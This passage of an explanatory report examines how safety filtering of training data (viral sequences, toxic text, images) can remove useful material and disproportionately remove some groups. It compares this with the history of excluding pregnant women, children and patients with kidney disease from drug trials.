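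Some virus researchers have built their own models, such as LucaVirus, which has one billion parameters and was trained on nearly all available viral sequences. In *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, it matched or beat general models, including some from the ESM and Evo families, on a range of virology tasks. Its developers say it can predict whether an antibody will bind to its target. The comparison shows that viral data is valuable, but it doesn't measure how much ability a model loses when that data is filtered out, because the models also differ in design and most ESM models did train on viruses.

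*ViroBench* (2026), a set of virus-related tests for DNA models, adds preliminary evidence that a well-chosen mix of viral data can partly make up for a model's smaller size. Training a specialized model still takes money and expertise that many laboratories lack. If the developers then publish a model with the missing ability, that also weakens the case for the filter.

Some developers of general models also include viruses. In May 2026, the research organization Biohub (2026) released ESMC, a newer model in the ESM family, trained on about 2.8 billion sequences "from across all of life". Bigot and colleagues list ESMC among the models whose training data includes viruses. Biohub's *ESMC 6B*, the documentation for the largest version, describes tests for dangerous abilities before release. It also describes restrictions on sequences from controlled pathogens, but these apply on Biohub's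 website and not to downloaded copies. Both vaccine researchers and the people the filter was meant to stop can therefore avoid ESM3-open's blind spot by choosing a different free model.

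## Which people and communities do the filters remove?

Filters for toxic or sexual text also remove harmless text, and some groups lose more of it than others. Women lose more than men, and speakers of African American English lose more than speakers of the English found on most web pages. The amounts vary widely between filters, and word lists usually remove more than toxicity classifiers. There is less evidence that models trained on the filtered text work worse for these groups, and that evidence comes from small models.

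### Why harmless text gets removed

The creators of C4, the web collection used in several of the toxicity experiments, deleted every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words. The list includes racial slurs but also "sex". It originally kept such words out of a search engine's suggestions, where a mistake does very little harm, but a mistake in filtering training data removes a whole page. A clinic's advice on contraception will probably contain the word "sex", a survivor's account of abuse may repeat what the abuser said, and gay writers may affectionately use an old slur for themselves. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) found in *Toxicity of the Commons* that in one set of historical newspapers, "bitch" always meant a female dog or other animal.

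A classifier can take context into account, but it learns from biased human labels. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) point out in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* that raters who don't know African American English often misjudge it as toxic. Much online abuse also targets minorities, so words like "gay" and "Muslim" are unusually common in the toxic examples, and a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

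### The pages missing from C4

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version built without the word list. They used a model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data to estimate which variety of English each page was written in. The list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

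They also grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by topic. Only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual, and other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. The filter was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a small sample they read, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were harmless, including some about same-sex marriage. Most of the removals in that sample were therefore what C4's creators intended.

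The dialect figures are less certain than they look. For *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of African American English checked about 1,000 C4 texts that the same model had assigned to the dialect. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts where the model was least confident, but only 23% of those where it was most confident. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and artists' names, so some of the 42% is probably such lists rather than people's own writing.

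The bias still looks real. Deas and colleagues also searched for grammatical features, such as leaving out "is" in "he at home", and all were less frequent after filtering with the word list. The team then tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality. Thirteen were more likely to remove African American English than white mainstream English, although this test also relied on the dialect model to choose the texts.

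### Mentions of women and men

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier counted the people mentioned in the removed text. They surveyed technical reports and chose seven filters that they could reproduce. Two were word lists, including C4's, three were toxicity classifiers, including Perspective, and two were quality classifiers, which keep documents that resemble a trusted source.

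The researchers took five samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, each with about 103,000 English documents. They used software to pick out people's names, then matched the names to Wikipedia and to Wikidata, a related database that records gender, birthplace and occupation. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people they could identify. They ran every filter on the samples and counted the mentions it removed. "Post-colonial" is their term for people from formerly colonized countries and for minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

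| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| HateBase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality (like Wikipedia) | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
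| Quality (like pages popular on Reddit) | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

All the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed mentions of Western women at a higher rate than mentions of Western men. All but Perspective also removed mentions of post-colonial women at a higher rate than mentions of post-colonial men. Profanity-check removed mentions of Western women at about four times the rate for Western men. With Perspective, the difference was about four mentions per sample, too few to mean much.

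These differences barely changed the overall balance between women and men. Across all groups, weighted by size, C4's word list removed 4.0% of the mentions of women and 2.2% of the mentions of men. This lowered women's share of mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%. The stricter quality filter instead raised it to 24.7%, a change about ten times as large. But that filter was a poor safety filter, because it left in 69% of the sentences that the word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged.

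C4's list probably has a larger effect in practice than Stranisci and Hardmeier found, because they used it to remove single sentences, while C4's creators used it to remove whole pages.

Pornography explains part of the gap between women and men. Among Western women, the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed pornographic actors most often, though that isn't one of the group's five most common occupations in the samples. The occupations removed for men were similar to men's occupations overall. Developers who filter out sexual content presumably want many of the pages about pornographic actors removed. Other removals are harder to defend. The HateBase list's most frequent matches include "slave" and "married to", so it can remove a sentence from a history of slavery or from an ordinary biography.

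The count covers only people with a Wikidata entry. Most people mentioned on the web have none, and Wikidata has more entries for men and Westerners than for women and people from elsewhere. A follow-up study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), therefore also searched for words describing gender and origin. Among sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, C4's word list had flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It had flagged 61.4% of those mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. For the two classifiers in the study, these gaps were less than three percentage points.

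These percentages leave out every sentence that passed all four filters, so they are not removal rates. They show that the word list singles out these groups more than the other filters do, but not how much of all writing about transgender people it would remove.

Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. They valued some sentences for their practical information, political viewpoints or first-person testimony. One classifier had flagged a description of how warts are examined, which one student wanted to keep for people with warts. The team chose many of the sentences because the automated systems disagreed on them, so the true share of mistaken removals may well be lower than 88.5%.

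### Do the trained models get worse?

These counts don't measure what a model loses from the filtering. Dodge and colleagues predicted that models trained on the filtered text would perform poorly on text from and about minorities, but they did not train any to check.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after removing pages that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the pages. They then compared how well these models and a standard C4 model predicted various texts.

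Filtering made every kind of text harder for language models to predict, but the effect was uneven. It was larger for Wikipedia sentences about actresses than for those about actors, for text about ethnic minorities than for text about European Americans, and for tweets in African American English than for tweets in White-aligned English.

The standard model had predicted sentences about actresses and actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, so filtering created that gap. The gap between dialects already existed. The standard model's loss was 5.53 on tweets in African American English and 4.77 on tweets in White-aligned English:

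e^(5.53 − 4.77) ≈ 2.1

On average, the model gave each correct token of the White-aligned tweets about 2.1 times as much probability as each correct token of the African American-aligned tweets. C4's word list had removed much of the African American English before this model's training, which may have contributed to the gap.

This is the best evidence that filtering for toxicity harms a model's grasp of particular groups' language. But even the mildest threshold was very strict, because only 0.6% of C4's pages score 0.5 or more. Welbl and colleagues also did not train a model on a random selection of pages as large as the filtered set. So part of the uneven damage might come from training on less text, if a model needs more data to learn the less common kinds of text.

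Prediction loss can also miss serious harm, as Welbl and colleagues show with a filter that screens a model's output instead of its training data. If the filter lets through at least a share ε of any kind of text, the loss on a text of n tokens rises by no more than:

−ln(ε) / n

If the filter blocked 99% of texts that mention actresses, the model would almost never write about them. Yet the loss on a 100-token text would rise by at most −ln(0.01) / 100 ≈ 0.046 per token, which looks negligible. A filter can therefore be biased even when the gap in loss is small, though a large gap is a sign of bias.

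Xu and colleagues applied four methods for reducing toxicity to GPT-2 after pretraining and gave it the first halves of tweets to continue. Crowdworkers compared its continuations with those of the original model. The methods lowered the quality of continuations more for tweets in African American English than for those in White-aligned English, and the modified models were especially likely to change the subject. A user would notice this kind of failure. The experiment did not test pretraining filters, so it shows only that methods relying on the same biased labels can cause such failures.

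More recently, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025), in *SLAyiNG*, collected 3,405 real sentences containing queer slang and tested one-billion-parameter models trained on different mixtures of data. The models that showed less bias against queer people tended to be worse at predicting the slang. A model trained on little text about queer people may have learned neither the stereotypes nor the vocabulary, so a developer who tests only for bias could mistake missing knowledge for an improvement. But the mixtures differed in many ways, so the result can't be attributed to safety filters alone.

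### How OpenAI rebalanced its images

OpenAI found a similar imbalance in 2022 while preparing DALL·E 2, a model that generates images from written descriptions. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company measured and largely corrected it. OpenAI used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from hundreds of millions of captioned training images, and set them to catch as many as possible, even if they also removed acceptable ones. The classifiers removed about 5% of the data, most of which did not violate the company's content policy.

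OpenAI checked the filters by training GLIDE, an earlier image model, once on the unfiltered data and once on the filtered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on unfiltered data produced more images of men than of women, while the one trained on filtered data produced almost only images of men.

The company then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. It suspected that the original data showed women in sexualized contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also be biased. Relative to "man", "woman" became about 9% less common (0.86 / 0.94 ≈ 0.91). That seems too small a drop to explain the near disappearance of female chief executives, so the loss may have been greater among certain kinds of image, or the model may have amplified the imbalance.

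OpenAI addressed this by giving the remaining images different weights in training. Its example is a collection that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two cats remain for every dog. Counting each dog twice restores the balance.

Real images don't come in such neat categories, so OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, showing it equal numbers from both. Each image's weight was:

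Weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

Applied to the cats and dogs, the formula gives:

| | Share before filtering | Share after filtering | P(unfiltered) | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 50% | 67% | 0.43 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Dogs | 50% | 33% | 0.60 | 1.50 | 50% |

A dog again counts twice as much as a cat.

OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier weak. A powerful one might learn exactly which images the filter removes. It would then give nearly the same weight to all the remaining images, because they all passed the filter. A weaker one detects only broad categories, such as pictures of women, and gives more weight to those that lost the most.

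After weighting, the frequency of "woman" was 1% below its original level and that of "man" was 1% above. (OpenAI lists the two words in the opposite order when reporting this result, but its earlier figures show which is which.) When OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with the new weights, its images came much closer to the unfiltered model's on the prompts that had shown bias. OpenAI did not publish counts of the images. The unfiltered model also showed chief executives mostly as men, and the method aimed only to undo the bias that filtering had added.

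A developer could try the same with text. To offset C4's word list, each remaining page in African American English would need to count about 1.6 times as much as a page in White-aligned English (0.938 / 0.58). But weighting works only if some examples of each kind remain, a requirement that statisticians call overlap. The list removed every page containing a listed word, so weighting could not bring back the reclaimed slurs. The remaining pages may also be poor examples of the dialect. In a study by Deas and colleagues, native speakers thought that 51% of the C4 texts with features of the dialect were probably not written by native speakers. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect, and giving these more weight would teach a model more of the imitation.

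## What happened when medicine excluded people from trials to protect them?

Keeping people out of drug trials protected some of them from injury, but it also left doctors with little evidence about treatments that many of those people later received. The harm was clearest when excluded people received a treatment anyway and responded differently from the people tested. Exclusion could also do harm when fear of an untested treatment kept people from getting its benefits.

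### Thalidomide and the 1977 guideline

Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in dozens of countries prescribed from the late 1950s to the early 1960s, often for morning sickness. It caused thousands of miscarriages and severe defects in about 10,000 babies, according to Moayad, Mihan and colleagues (2025) in *Inclusion of women who are pregnant, lactating, or of reproductive potential*. Many of the babies had missing or shortened limbs. Animal studies had not revealed the danger, and nobody had properly tested the drug in pregnant women before it went on sale.

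The United States escaped most of the damage because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the drug without better evidence that it was safe. But the company that hoped to sell it there had already given samples to doctors, who tried them on about 20,000 patients. Seventeen affected babies were born in the country, some to women who had taken these samples.

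A carefully monitored trial might have revealed the danger after a few dozen births instead of thousands. But it would also have exposed fetuses to the drug, and regulators came to give that risk more weight.

Diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage, added to their concern. In 1971, researchers linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it. Dieckmann and colleagues had reported in 1953 that DES did not prevent miscarriage in a trial of about 1,600 pregnant women in Chicago, but doctors kept prescribing it for nearly two decades. The trial was also far too short to detect a cancer that appeared when the daughters were teenagers or young women. So testing a drug in pregnancy doesn't guarantee that its harms will show up in time, or that doctors will act on the results.

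In 1977, the FDA advised companies to keep women who could become pregnant out of the earliest drug trials. The FDA's later account, *Gender Studies in Product Development*, traces the policy partly to thalidomide and DES. It adds that early trials often started before animal tests for birth defects were complete and offered participants no clear medical benefit.

*Competitive Problems in the Drug Industry* (Lemke, 1979), a report for the US Senate, reprinted the guideline, which covered any "premenopausal female capable of becoming pregnant", including single women, women using contraception and women whose husbands had had vasectomies. It allowed women in prison, but not women in mental institutions, to be considered unlikely to become pregnant.

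The guideline was advisory, and it did not exclude women from all trials. Women could join later trials once earlier ones had shown that the drug was reasonably safe and effective and the company had completed certain animal studies. They could also receive an experimental drug at any stage if it might save or prolong their lives. But women's health advocates argued that the policy discouraged the inclusion of women in later trials too, and the FDA reversed it in 1993.

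The guideline also advised companies to leave children and people with serious heart, liver or kidney disease out of most first-stage trials. Later trials could cautiously include people with other illnesses, because they would probably receive the drug after approval. When trials leave these patients out, doctors have to treat them without direct evidence, as happened with the heart drug spironolactone.

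### How rarely trials include pregnant women

Most trials now include women, but very few include pregnant women. In *Analysis of 4616 clinical trial initial submissions*, Manfrin, Lee and colleagues (2025) counted the applications to start clinical trials that the UK medicines regulator received between February 2019 and October 2023. About 90% of the trials were open to both sexes, but only 1.1% included pregnant women and 0.6% included breastfeeding women.

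Counts from the United States and Europe are similarly low:

| Trials counted | Total | Included pregnant women |
|---|---|---|
| Applications to the UK regulator, 2019–2023 | 4,616 | 52 (1.1%) |
| Randomized drug trials open to women aged 18 to 45, mostly in the US or funded by industry, 2008–2023 | 44,160 | 362 (0.8%) |
| Trials in a European Medicines Agency count | 11,477 | 42 (0.4%) |

The European figures come from a presentation by de Vries in *shifting the paradigm on medicines in pregnancy & breastfeeding*, and the American figures from Bilinski and Emanuel (2025), *Fewer than 1% of United States clinical drug trials enroll pregnant participants*.

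The UK percentage slightly exaggerates the problem because some trials, such as those of prostate cancer drugs, could never have included pregnant women. Only 1,528 of the UK applications listed women who could become pregnant among the participants, but the 52 trials are just 3.4% even of those. Bilinski and Emanuel avoided part of this difficulty by counting only trials open to women of childbearing age. Three-quarters of those trials explicitly excluded pregnant women, and most of the rest didn't mention pregnancy. The researchers looked more closely at 50 of the trials that didn't mention it and found no sign that any had enrolled a pregnant woman.

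The few trials that do include pregnant women are mostly about pregnancy itself. Of the 362 that Bilinski and Emanuel found, 136 were about labor and delivery, 80 about conditions such as pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy), and 53 about premature labor. Only 19 were about long-term illnesses such as asthma, diabetes or depression, while the same data included 116 trials on erectile dysfunction. The share of trials that included pregnant women hardly changed over the 15 years.

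Researchers often exclude pregnant women from trials without explaining why. Moayad and colleagues cite a review of 1,333 randomized trials, which found that only about 11% of the trials that excluded pregnant women gave a reason. Another trial excluded them from a digital health program for people with diabetes, also without explanation.

Fear of lawsuits is one likely reason companies have rarely run trials involving pregnant or breastfeeding women. But *Advancing maternal and perinatal health through clinical trials* (Dey, Widmer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey of American legal cases that found little if any evidence of liability from such trials, and much more from women's use of drugs in pregnancy after approval. Because the trials are rare, the lack of lawsuits isn't strong evidence that they are legally safe. The survey does suggest that avoiding trials shifts the legal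 risk to the period after approval rather than removing it.

Pregnant women still need medicines. About 94% of them take at least one, according to Bilinski, Emanuel and Ciaranello (2025), in *Sins of Omission*. Their doctors often have little evidence to guide them. *How Machine Learning Can Help Close Evidence Gaps for Drug Safety* reports that, of the 290 new medicines the FDA approved from 2010 to 2019, fewer than 20% had labels that included human data on pregnancy and breastfeeding. It also describes a survey of more than 1,200 women. Of those who had stopped a medicine, or lowered or missed a dose, during pregnancy, more than a third had done so without advice from a health professional.

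### What three missing trials might have changed

Bilinski and colleagues estimated the harm from this lack of evidence by modeling hypothetical trials of thalidomide, Covid-19 vaccines, and the HIV drug dolutegravir. For each, they compared what happened with what might have happened if a trial had first given the treatment to 200 pregnant women and compared them with 200 others. US guidelines on HIV in pregnancy use the same number because it gives an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in major birth defects.

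The benefit comes almost entirely from how people would have reacted to the results, so the assumptions about their behavior matter a great deal.

| Case | Assumed effect of a trial | Estimated harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, 1956–1962 | Nobody outside the trial takes the drug | 7,967 babies harmed, of whom 2,988 died |
| Covid-19 vaccines, US, March to November 2021 | Pregnant women get vaccinated at the same rate as other women of the same age in the same state | 71 maternal deaths and 139 stillbirths |
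| Dolutegravir, worldwide, over five years | Use among women aged 16 to 49 rises as it did among men | 3,228 deaths of women |

The thalidomide estimate is the simplest. Bilinski and colleagues assumed that the drug harmed one in six exposed babies, and used a conservative total of 8,000 affected babies:

Babies harmed in the trial: 200 × 1/6 ≈ 33

Babies spared: 8,000 − 33 = 7,967, or 99.6%

The effect was so large that even a trial with 50 treated women would almost certainly have produced at least two cases of the defects, which otherwise occurred in about one in 50,000 births. It would have harmed about eight babies, though doctors would probably have stopped either trial early.

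This is strong evidence that a trial would have been better than selling thalidomide untested, but weaker evidence about excluding pregnant women today, because the alternative to a trial is no longer unrestricted sale. Modern animal studies might identify a similar drug before any woman took it, and Bilinski and colleagues accept that doctors would now react faster.

They also estimated whether a trial would have looked worthwhile in advance, when nobody knew about the harm. They put the cost of testing at $100 million and valued a year of healthy life at $100,000. Severe nausea counts as losing 11.4% of full health, and it lasts about 45 days:

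Value of relief per woman: 0.114 × 45/365 × $100,000 ≈ $1,405

Women needed to cover the cost: $100,000,000 / $1,405 ≈ 71,000

If thalidomide had been safe and the trial had persuaded about 71,000 more women to use it, the relief alone would have justified the cost of the trial. This calculation leaves out the company's incentives, since a company that can sell a drug for use in pregnancy without such a trial has little reason to pay for one.

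#### Covid-19 vaccines

The first trials of Covid-19 vaccines excluded pregnant women. The FDA authorized the vaccines in December 2020 without advising against their use in pregnancy, but the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did not recommend them for pregnant women until August 2021. Pregnant women were slower than other women to get vaccinated. The virus was especially dangerous to them, and Bilinski and colleagues estimate that infection with the Delta variant added 17 stillbirths per 1,000 pregnancies.

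The model estimates that vaccinating pregnant women at the same rate as similar women who weren't pregnant would have prevented about 20% of Covid-related maternal deaths and stillbirths over nine months. *Improving Development of Drug Treatments for Pregnant Women and the Fetus* (David, Ahmadzia and colleagues, 2022) cites an official report from October 2021 that one in five of the most critically ill Covid patients in British hospitals were unvaccinated pregnant women.

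It is less certain that a trial would have closed the gap. With 200 women in each group, about one stillbirth would have been expected in each, so the trial couldn't have shown that vaccination prevented stillbirths. It could have shown that pregnant women produced antibodies and that common side effects were no worse, but some women might have remained hesitant. David and colleagues note that uptake stayed low despite active campaigns, although they attribute this to the limited safety data. However, pregnant American women had been more willing than the comparison groups to get the 2019 flu vaccine, for which much more evidence was available, and this supports the model.

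The model also assumes that vaccination removes all the added risk from Covid, which probably overstates the benefit. But it leaves out other benefits, such as protection for newborns. David and colleagues report that babies whose mothers were vaccinated during pregnancy were 61% less likely to be admitted to hospital with Covid in their first six months.

#### Dolutegravir

Dolutegravir works better than older HIV drugs and has fewer side effects. Botswana began offering it to all adults with HIV in 2016, including women who might become pregnant. Researchers there then found neural tube defects, which affect the brain or spine, in 0.94% of 426 babies exposed to the drug. This was about ten times the usual rate, but only four babies. In 2018, the World Health Organization advised caution for women who might conceive, and many countries stopped offering them the drug. Larger samples did not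 confirm the danger, and the organization reversed its advice in 2019.

By then, women's use of the drug had fallen well behind men's. Bilinski and colleagues multiplied the number of women of childbearing age on HIV treatment by this gap (26.2 percentage points) and by the drug's estimated reduction in the risk of death:

14,000,000 × 0.262 × 0.00088 ≈ 3,228 deaths

The women in this calculation died of HIV because of a false alarm about birth defects, so the estimate depends on whether a trial could have prevented that alarm. A trial with 200 women per group would have had less than a 1% chance of detecting a rise in neural tube defects to 1%. Finding no cases would not have been very reassuring either, because a group of 200 would have had none about 13% of the time even if the true risk had been 1% (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). Bilinski and colleagues calculate that a trial with 1,000 women per group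 would have had an 83% chance of detecting the rise.

Timing is also a problem, because the neural tube closes about four weeks after conception, before many women know they are pregnant. A trial that enrolled women during pregnancy would mostly have missed this risk. Researchers would have had to enroll women before pregnancy and follow those who conceived.

The dolutegravir estimate is therefore the least convincing of the three as an argument for a modest trial, but it shows the danger of having so little evidence that four cases could change policy in many countries. Bilinski and colleagues describe all their results as illustrations rather than precise estimates. They also selected the cases, and in all three a trial would have given a clear result. For many drugs, the result would be less clear and the trial less useful.

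### Spironolactone after the RALES trial

Spironolactone shows how a sensible exclusion from a sound trial can still lead to harm. The drug treats heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly. It blocks aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt and remove potassium. Blocking it helps the heart but leaves more potassium in the blood, and too much potassium (hyperkalemia) can stop the heart. Many patients also take ACE inhibitors, which raise potassium further. The risk is greatest for people with weak kidneys, which remove less of the excess.

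Pitt, Zannad and colleagues (1999) tested the drug in the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study (RALES). They enrolled 1,663 patients with severe heart failure, most of whom were already taking an ACE inhibitor. They excluded anyone with potassium above 5.0 millimoles per liter or creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly, above 2.5 milligrams per deciliter. They measured potassium every four weeks for the first 12 weeks and less often after that.

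The trial ended early because the results were so good. Over about two years, 46% of patients taking a placebo died, compared with 35% of those taking spironolactone. *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction*, a review of difficulties in treating heart failure, reports that severe hyperkalemia was rare in both groups, with 10 cases on placebo and 14 on spironolactone.

Doctors quickly began to prescribe the drug more after the trial, and the review describes an American study in which prescriptions rose sevenfold. In 31% of cases, the patient had potassium or creatinine levels that would have ruled them out of RALES, so the trial had not shown the drug to be safe for them.

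For *Rates of Hyperkalemia after Publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study* (2004), Juurlink, Mamdani and colleagues linked prescription and hospital records for more than 1.3 million people aged 66 or older in Ontario, Canada. The table shows rates per 1,000 patients who were taking ACE inhibitors and had recently been in hospital for heart failure.

| Rate per 1,000 patients | 1994 | 2001 |
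|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone prescriptions | 34 | 149 |
| Hospital admissions for high potassium | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Deaths associated with those admissions | 0.3 | 2.0 |

Juurlink and colleagues compared these rates with the earlier trend and estimated that older heart-failure patients on ACE inhibitors had about 560 more admissions for high potassium in 2001 than expected (95% confidence interval 285 to 754) and 73 more deaths in hospital (27 to 120). They found no significant fall in readmissions for heart failure or in deaths from all causes, although RALES had led doctors to expect both.

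The rise in hospital admissions closely followed the rise in prescriptions, which makes the drug a likely cause. But researchers could not tell from the records how many of the extra admissions came from the groups RALES had excluded. Doctors outside the trial may also have tested patients' blood less often, used higher doses or treated older patients.

Wei, Struthers and colleagues (2010) studied the Tayside region of Scotland, where spironolactone prescriptions also rose sharply after RALES. They found no matching rise in hospital admissions for high potassium, and suggested that careful monitoring might explain this. So the missing evidence created a danger in Ontario that doctors could apparently have avoided with regular blood tests.

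Later studies looked more directly at patients with kidney disease. In *Long-Term Effects of Spironolactone on Kidney Function and Hyperkalemia-Associated Hospitalization*, patients taking spironolactone were admitted to hospital with high potassium about three times as often as those not taking it (54.8 versus 18.6 admissions per 1,000 patients per year), but did not die significantly more often. *Effect of spironolactone on cardiovascular and renal outcomes* found a 23% higher risk of death among users, but a 21% lower risk of stroke. Neither study assigned the drug at random, so users may have been sicker to begin with.

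A randomized trial gives a better idea of the trade-off, although it studied a different type of heart failure. *Hyperkalemia in heart failure* reports results from the American part of that trial, TOPCAT. For every 100 patients with considerably reduced kidney function, treatment with spironolactone would prevent about nine of the serious events the trial was designed to reduce, but about 27 patients would have to stop taking the drug because of high potassium.

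Because of the RALES exclusions, doctors didn't know how dangerous the drug was for patients with weak kidneys, or whether some of those patients would benefit from it if they had enough blood tests.

### Children as "therapeutic orphans"

In the 1960s, the American pediatrician Harry Shirkey called children "therapeutic orphans". A 1962 law had required companies to prove that new drugs worked, but many companies tested their drugs only in adults. They then put disclaimers about children on the labels, and doctors had to choose between withholding a drug and guessing the dose.

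Those guesses could be fatal, because babies process drugs differently from adults. In the 1950s, American hospitals gave the antibiotic chloramphenicol to premature babies to prevent infection. Burns, Hodgman and Cass (1959) noticed an unusual number of deaths at a Los Angeles hospital and compared treatments. Among babies at high risk of infection, 60% of those given chloramphenicol alone died, compared with 19% of those given no antibiotic. Newborns' livers can't yet break the drug down quickly enough, so doses based on older patients built up to poisonous levels.

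The deaths resulted from a lack of testing, not from a rule meant to protect newborns. But excluding people from trials to protect them leaves the same gap in the evidence. In this case, a fairly small comparison was enough to reveal the danger.

Children now take part in trials more often than pregnant women do, but the youngest are rarely included. Manfrin and colleagues found that 14.4% of UK trial applications included adolescents and 9.5% included children aged two to 11, but only 1.4% included newborns and 0.5% premature babies. The youngest children differ most from adults, so extrapolating from adults is least reliable for the age group with the least trial evidence.

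### Exclusions that prevented injury

Some exclusions were clearly right. Isotretinoin, an acne drug that the FDA approved in 1982, caused birth defects in animals, so its makers kept pregnant women out of trials and warned doctors not to prescribe it during pregnancy. Some women took it while pregnant anyway, and Lammer and colleagues (1985) followed 36 of these pregnancies from before their outcomes were known. Eight ended in miscarriage, and five of the 28 babies born had major malformations. A trial in pregnant women would have injured babies to confirm a danger researchers already had good reason to expect.

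Trials can also reveal unexpected harms, but participants may suffer them. In the Netherlands, Pels and colleagues (2020) gave sildenafil, the drug in Viagra, or a placebo to 216 pregnant women whose babies were growing far too slowly. They hoped the drug would improve blood flow to the placenta. Instead, about 19% of newborns in the sildenafil group developed high blood pressure in the lungs, compared with 5% in the placebo group, and the researchers stopped the trial early. Excluding pregnant women would have spared these babies, but some doctors were already interested in using sildenafil for this purpose, and without a trial more babies might have been exposed before anyone noticed the problem.

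Moayad and colleagues want far more trials to include pregnant women, but they accept several reasons for leaving them out, including a known or plausible risk of harm, a condition that doesn't affect pregnant women, and a treatment that is unlikely to help them. If researchers interpret "plausible" broadly enough, it can cover almost any new drug.

### Exclusions that may have made little difference

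People who call for more women in trials often cite zolpidem, a sleeping pill sold as Ambien. In 2013, the FDA halved the recommended starting dose for women, from 10 to 5 milligrams for the standard tablet. Eight hours after a 10-milligram dose, about 15% of women but only 3% of men had drug levels in their blood that could impair their driving.

The difference in blood levels is well established, but its practical importance is disputed. *Zolpidem and Gender*, a review by Greenblatt, Harmatz and Roth (2019), found no good evidence that the standard dose put women at particular risk, and argued that the lower dose might leave some women's insomnia undertreated. Zolpidem is also a poor example of exclusion, since women had taken part in its trials. The delay came from how researchers and regulators used the data on women.

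Cancer trials provide broader evidence that many exclusions don't hide much. In *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI*, Liu, Rizzo and colleagues (2021) used the health records of 61,094 Americans with advanced lung cancer to imitate completed trials. They selected patients who would have met a trial's criteria, compared those who had received each treatment, and adjusted for other differences between them. They then relaxed the criteria and repeated the comparison.

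Liu and colleagues measured each treatment's effect with a hazard ratio, which compares death rates in two groups. A ratio of 0.8 means patients on the new treatment die at a rate 20% lower than those on the older one. Many common eligibility criteria, including several based on blood tests, barely changed the ratio. When the researchers removed the criteria that served little purpose, the number of eligible patients more than doubled on average. The hazard ratio fell by an average of 0.05, so the treatments looked slightly more effective in the broader group.

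The study includes only patients whom doctors chose to treat. If doctors avoided a drug in patients who seemed likely to do badly on it, the records would understate how differently those patients respond. But the study is good evidence that trials exclude many people who would respond much like the participants.

The blood tests in RALES did identify the patients at greatest risk, because spironolactone raises potassium and its danger depends directly on a patient's potassium level and kidney function. Excluding patients based on a blood test that has little to do with how a drug works is much less likely to hide an important difference.

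### When exclusion does damage

A treatment can injure the people whom trials left out only if they respond to it differently from the people tested and receive it anyway. If they respond in the same way, doctors can safely extrapolate from the trial. People who never receive the treatment can't be injured by it, although they may lose a benefit.

| | Most excluded people received the treatment | Most went without it |
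|---|---|---|
| They respond differently, and worse | Injury: chloramphenicol in newborns | Protection: isotretinoin in pregnancy |
| They respond similarly | Little damage: probably many patients left out of lung cancer trials | Lost benefit: Covid-19 vaccines in pregnancy |

A treatment rarely affects everyone in a group the same way. Some patients with weak kidneys may benefit from spironolactone while others are in danger from it, and a treatment can be safe late in pregnancy but harmful in the first weeks. The harm also depends on how many people receive the treatment and how quickly doctors notice a problem. Thousands of pregnant women took thalidomide before doctors connected it with birth defects, whereas a blood test can show that a patient's potassium is rising on spironolactone before it causes harm.

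Trial designers often can't know whether the people they exclude would respond differently to the drug. Animal studies and knowledge of how the drug works may help them predict this, as they did with isotretinoin. Predicting who will later receive the drug is usually easier. Heart failure and kidney disease often occur together, so doctors were bound to see patients who needed spironolactone but would not have qualified for RALES.

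## How has medicine tried to close the gaps, and has it worked?

The most productive approach has been to require companies to study the missing group directly, as American laws on children's medicines have done since the late 1990s. Rules about who enrolls in trials have had more effect on enrollment than on what doctors know. Pregnant women are still missing from nearly all trials, and the international guideline meant to include them was still a draft in late 2026. Researchers can also extend existing results to untested groups, but only by making assumptions about how those groups respond.

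### Requiring trials to enroll women and minorities

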